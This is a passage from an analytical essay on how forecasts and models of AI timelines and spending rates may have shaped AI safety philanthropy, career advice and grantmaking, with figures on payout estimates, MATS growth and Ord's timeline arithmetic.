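The evidence that shorter timelines influenced funders is stronger. Berger and Tuna both cite the pace of AI progress, and their spending rose, as most people would expect. Wealth and better research opportunities also contributed, so shorter timelines don't explain the whole increase.

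Funders may still have used a model privately. Cook and Corlouer published their program so that funders could enter their own beliefs, and a funder could do so without leaving a public trace. The ideas could also have reached Open Philanthropy through Max Daniel, who worked there and sat on the patient fund's committee with Trammell. Suppose a funder is equally likely to have used the program or not, and one user in five would mention it publicly. If the funder says nothing, the chance that it used the program falls only from 50% to 44%.

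### The 10% rate

People now often quote a different spending rate, 10% a year, for the new fortunes made in AI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. A 10% payout would be around $37 billion a year, according to the technology news site TNW. Berger repeated the estimate as roughly $40 billion in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, if donors "spend as fast as Nan modeled".

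The complaint that models restate their assumptions is right in this case. The 10% is an assumption about what donors will do, and multiplying it by their assets does not show that it is a good rate. A 5% payout would produce $18.5 billion a year, and a 20% payout $74 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls 10% reasonable but warns that both the rate and the assets are highly uncertain.

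This estimate has had more visible use than Cook and Corlouer's, perhaps because anyone can follow it. But readers could easily mistake its forecast of 10% for a recommendation, and a donor can't use the estimate to judge whether 10% is too slow.

### Career and research advice

In a 2014 paper, Ord advised setting the direction and building up the field first, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Open Philanthropy's early AI grants fit this advice. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, and mostly paid for training programmes and new research centres. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

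This growth supports Ord's argument that early work can multiply later work. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy followed his paper, because Berger gives a simpler explanation. The field was very small and lacked both talent and a clear strategy, so a funder could have chosen training programmes without reading anything about timing.

Cotton-Barratt's influence is equally hard to separate from other causes. He tentatively recommended more attention to the possibility that AI would arrive early, and many people now work on it. But the rapid progress of AI since then would have led people to do so anyway. We could credit either paper only if a researcher or careers adviser said it changed what they did or recommended.

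80,000 Hours, a large careers organisation, published a long podcast interview with Trammell about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). The interview is evidence of interest in the idea, but not that listeners changed their plans. One reader said that Ord's recent talk on AI timelines had sped up a major life decision, which is better evidence of influence, though only on one person.

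### Arguments about urgency in 2026

That talk became *Broad Timelines*, which relies on informal argument and on multiplying a project's value by the chance that it pays off in time. Ord collects forecasts of when AI will transform the world and gives his own, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

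On Ord's forecast, a ten-year project has slightly more than a 50% chance of producing its benefits in time, so it is worth choosing if it is about twice as good as the quicker alternative. Ord also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. On that forecast, even a five-year project has less than a 50% chance of finishing before such AI arrives. Simply multiplying a project's value by its chance of finishing in time is enough to show that career decisions depend on the timeline.

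Ord's other main consideration, which would benefit from a fuller model, is that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He says this makes direct work more valuable now and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect makes direct work today three times as valuable, a five-year project with an 80% chance of finishing in time has to be 3.75 times as good as the direct work, instead of 1.25 times. The estimate that long projects survive about half the time therefore depends on how quickly the field will grow, which Cotton-Barratt's models include and Ord's calculation does not.

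Some advocates of faster spending want funders to offer grants of $100 million or more for safety research done largely by AI systems. Their argument, also informal, is that AGI may arrive soon, that ordinary grants cannot use money quickly enough, and that automated research could use much more. In one version, a team starts with $5 million, receives another $14 million if its results improve enough with spending, and receives $108 million more if they keep improving.

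These conditions would test how fast returns diminish, which Cook had to guess. If his exponent of 0.3 held for a single project, a grant 22 times as large would buy only 2.5 times as much research. A much steeper rise would be a reason to spend more on that project. The test depends on a good measure of safety, however, because a team could find more faults in AI systems without making those systems much safer.

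Gan's models of pacing are meant for regulators, but the regulator in them is hypothetical. It is unclear whether any official body has used such a model. This would be easier to check for an agency than for a private funder if the agency had to publish the reasoning behind its rules. We could then replace its estimate of how productive safety research is with a different one and see whether the rule would change.
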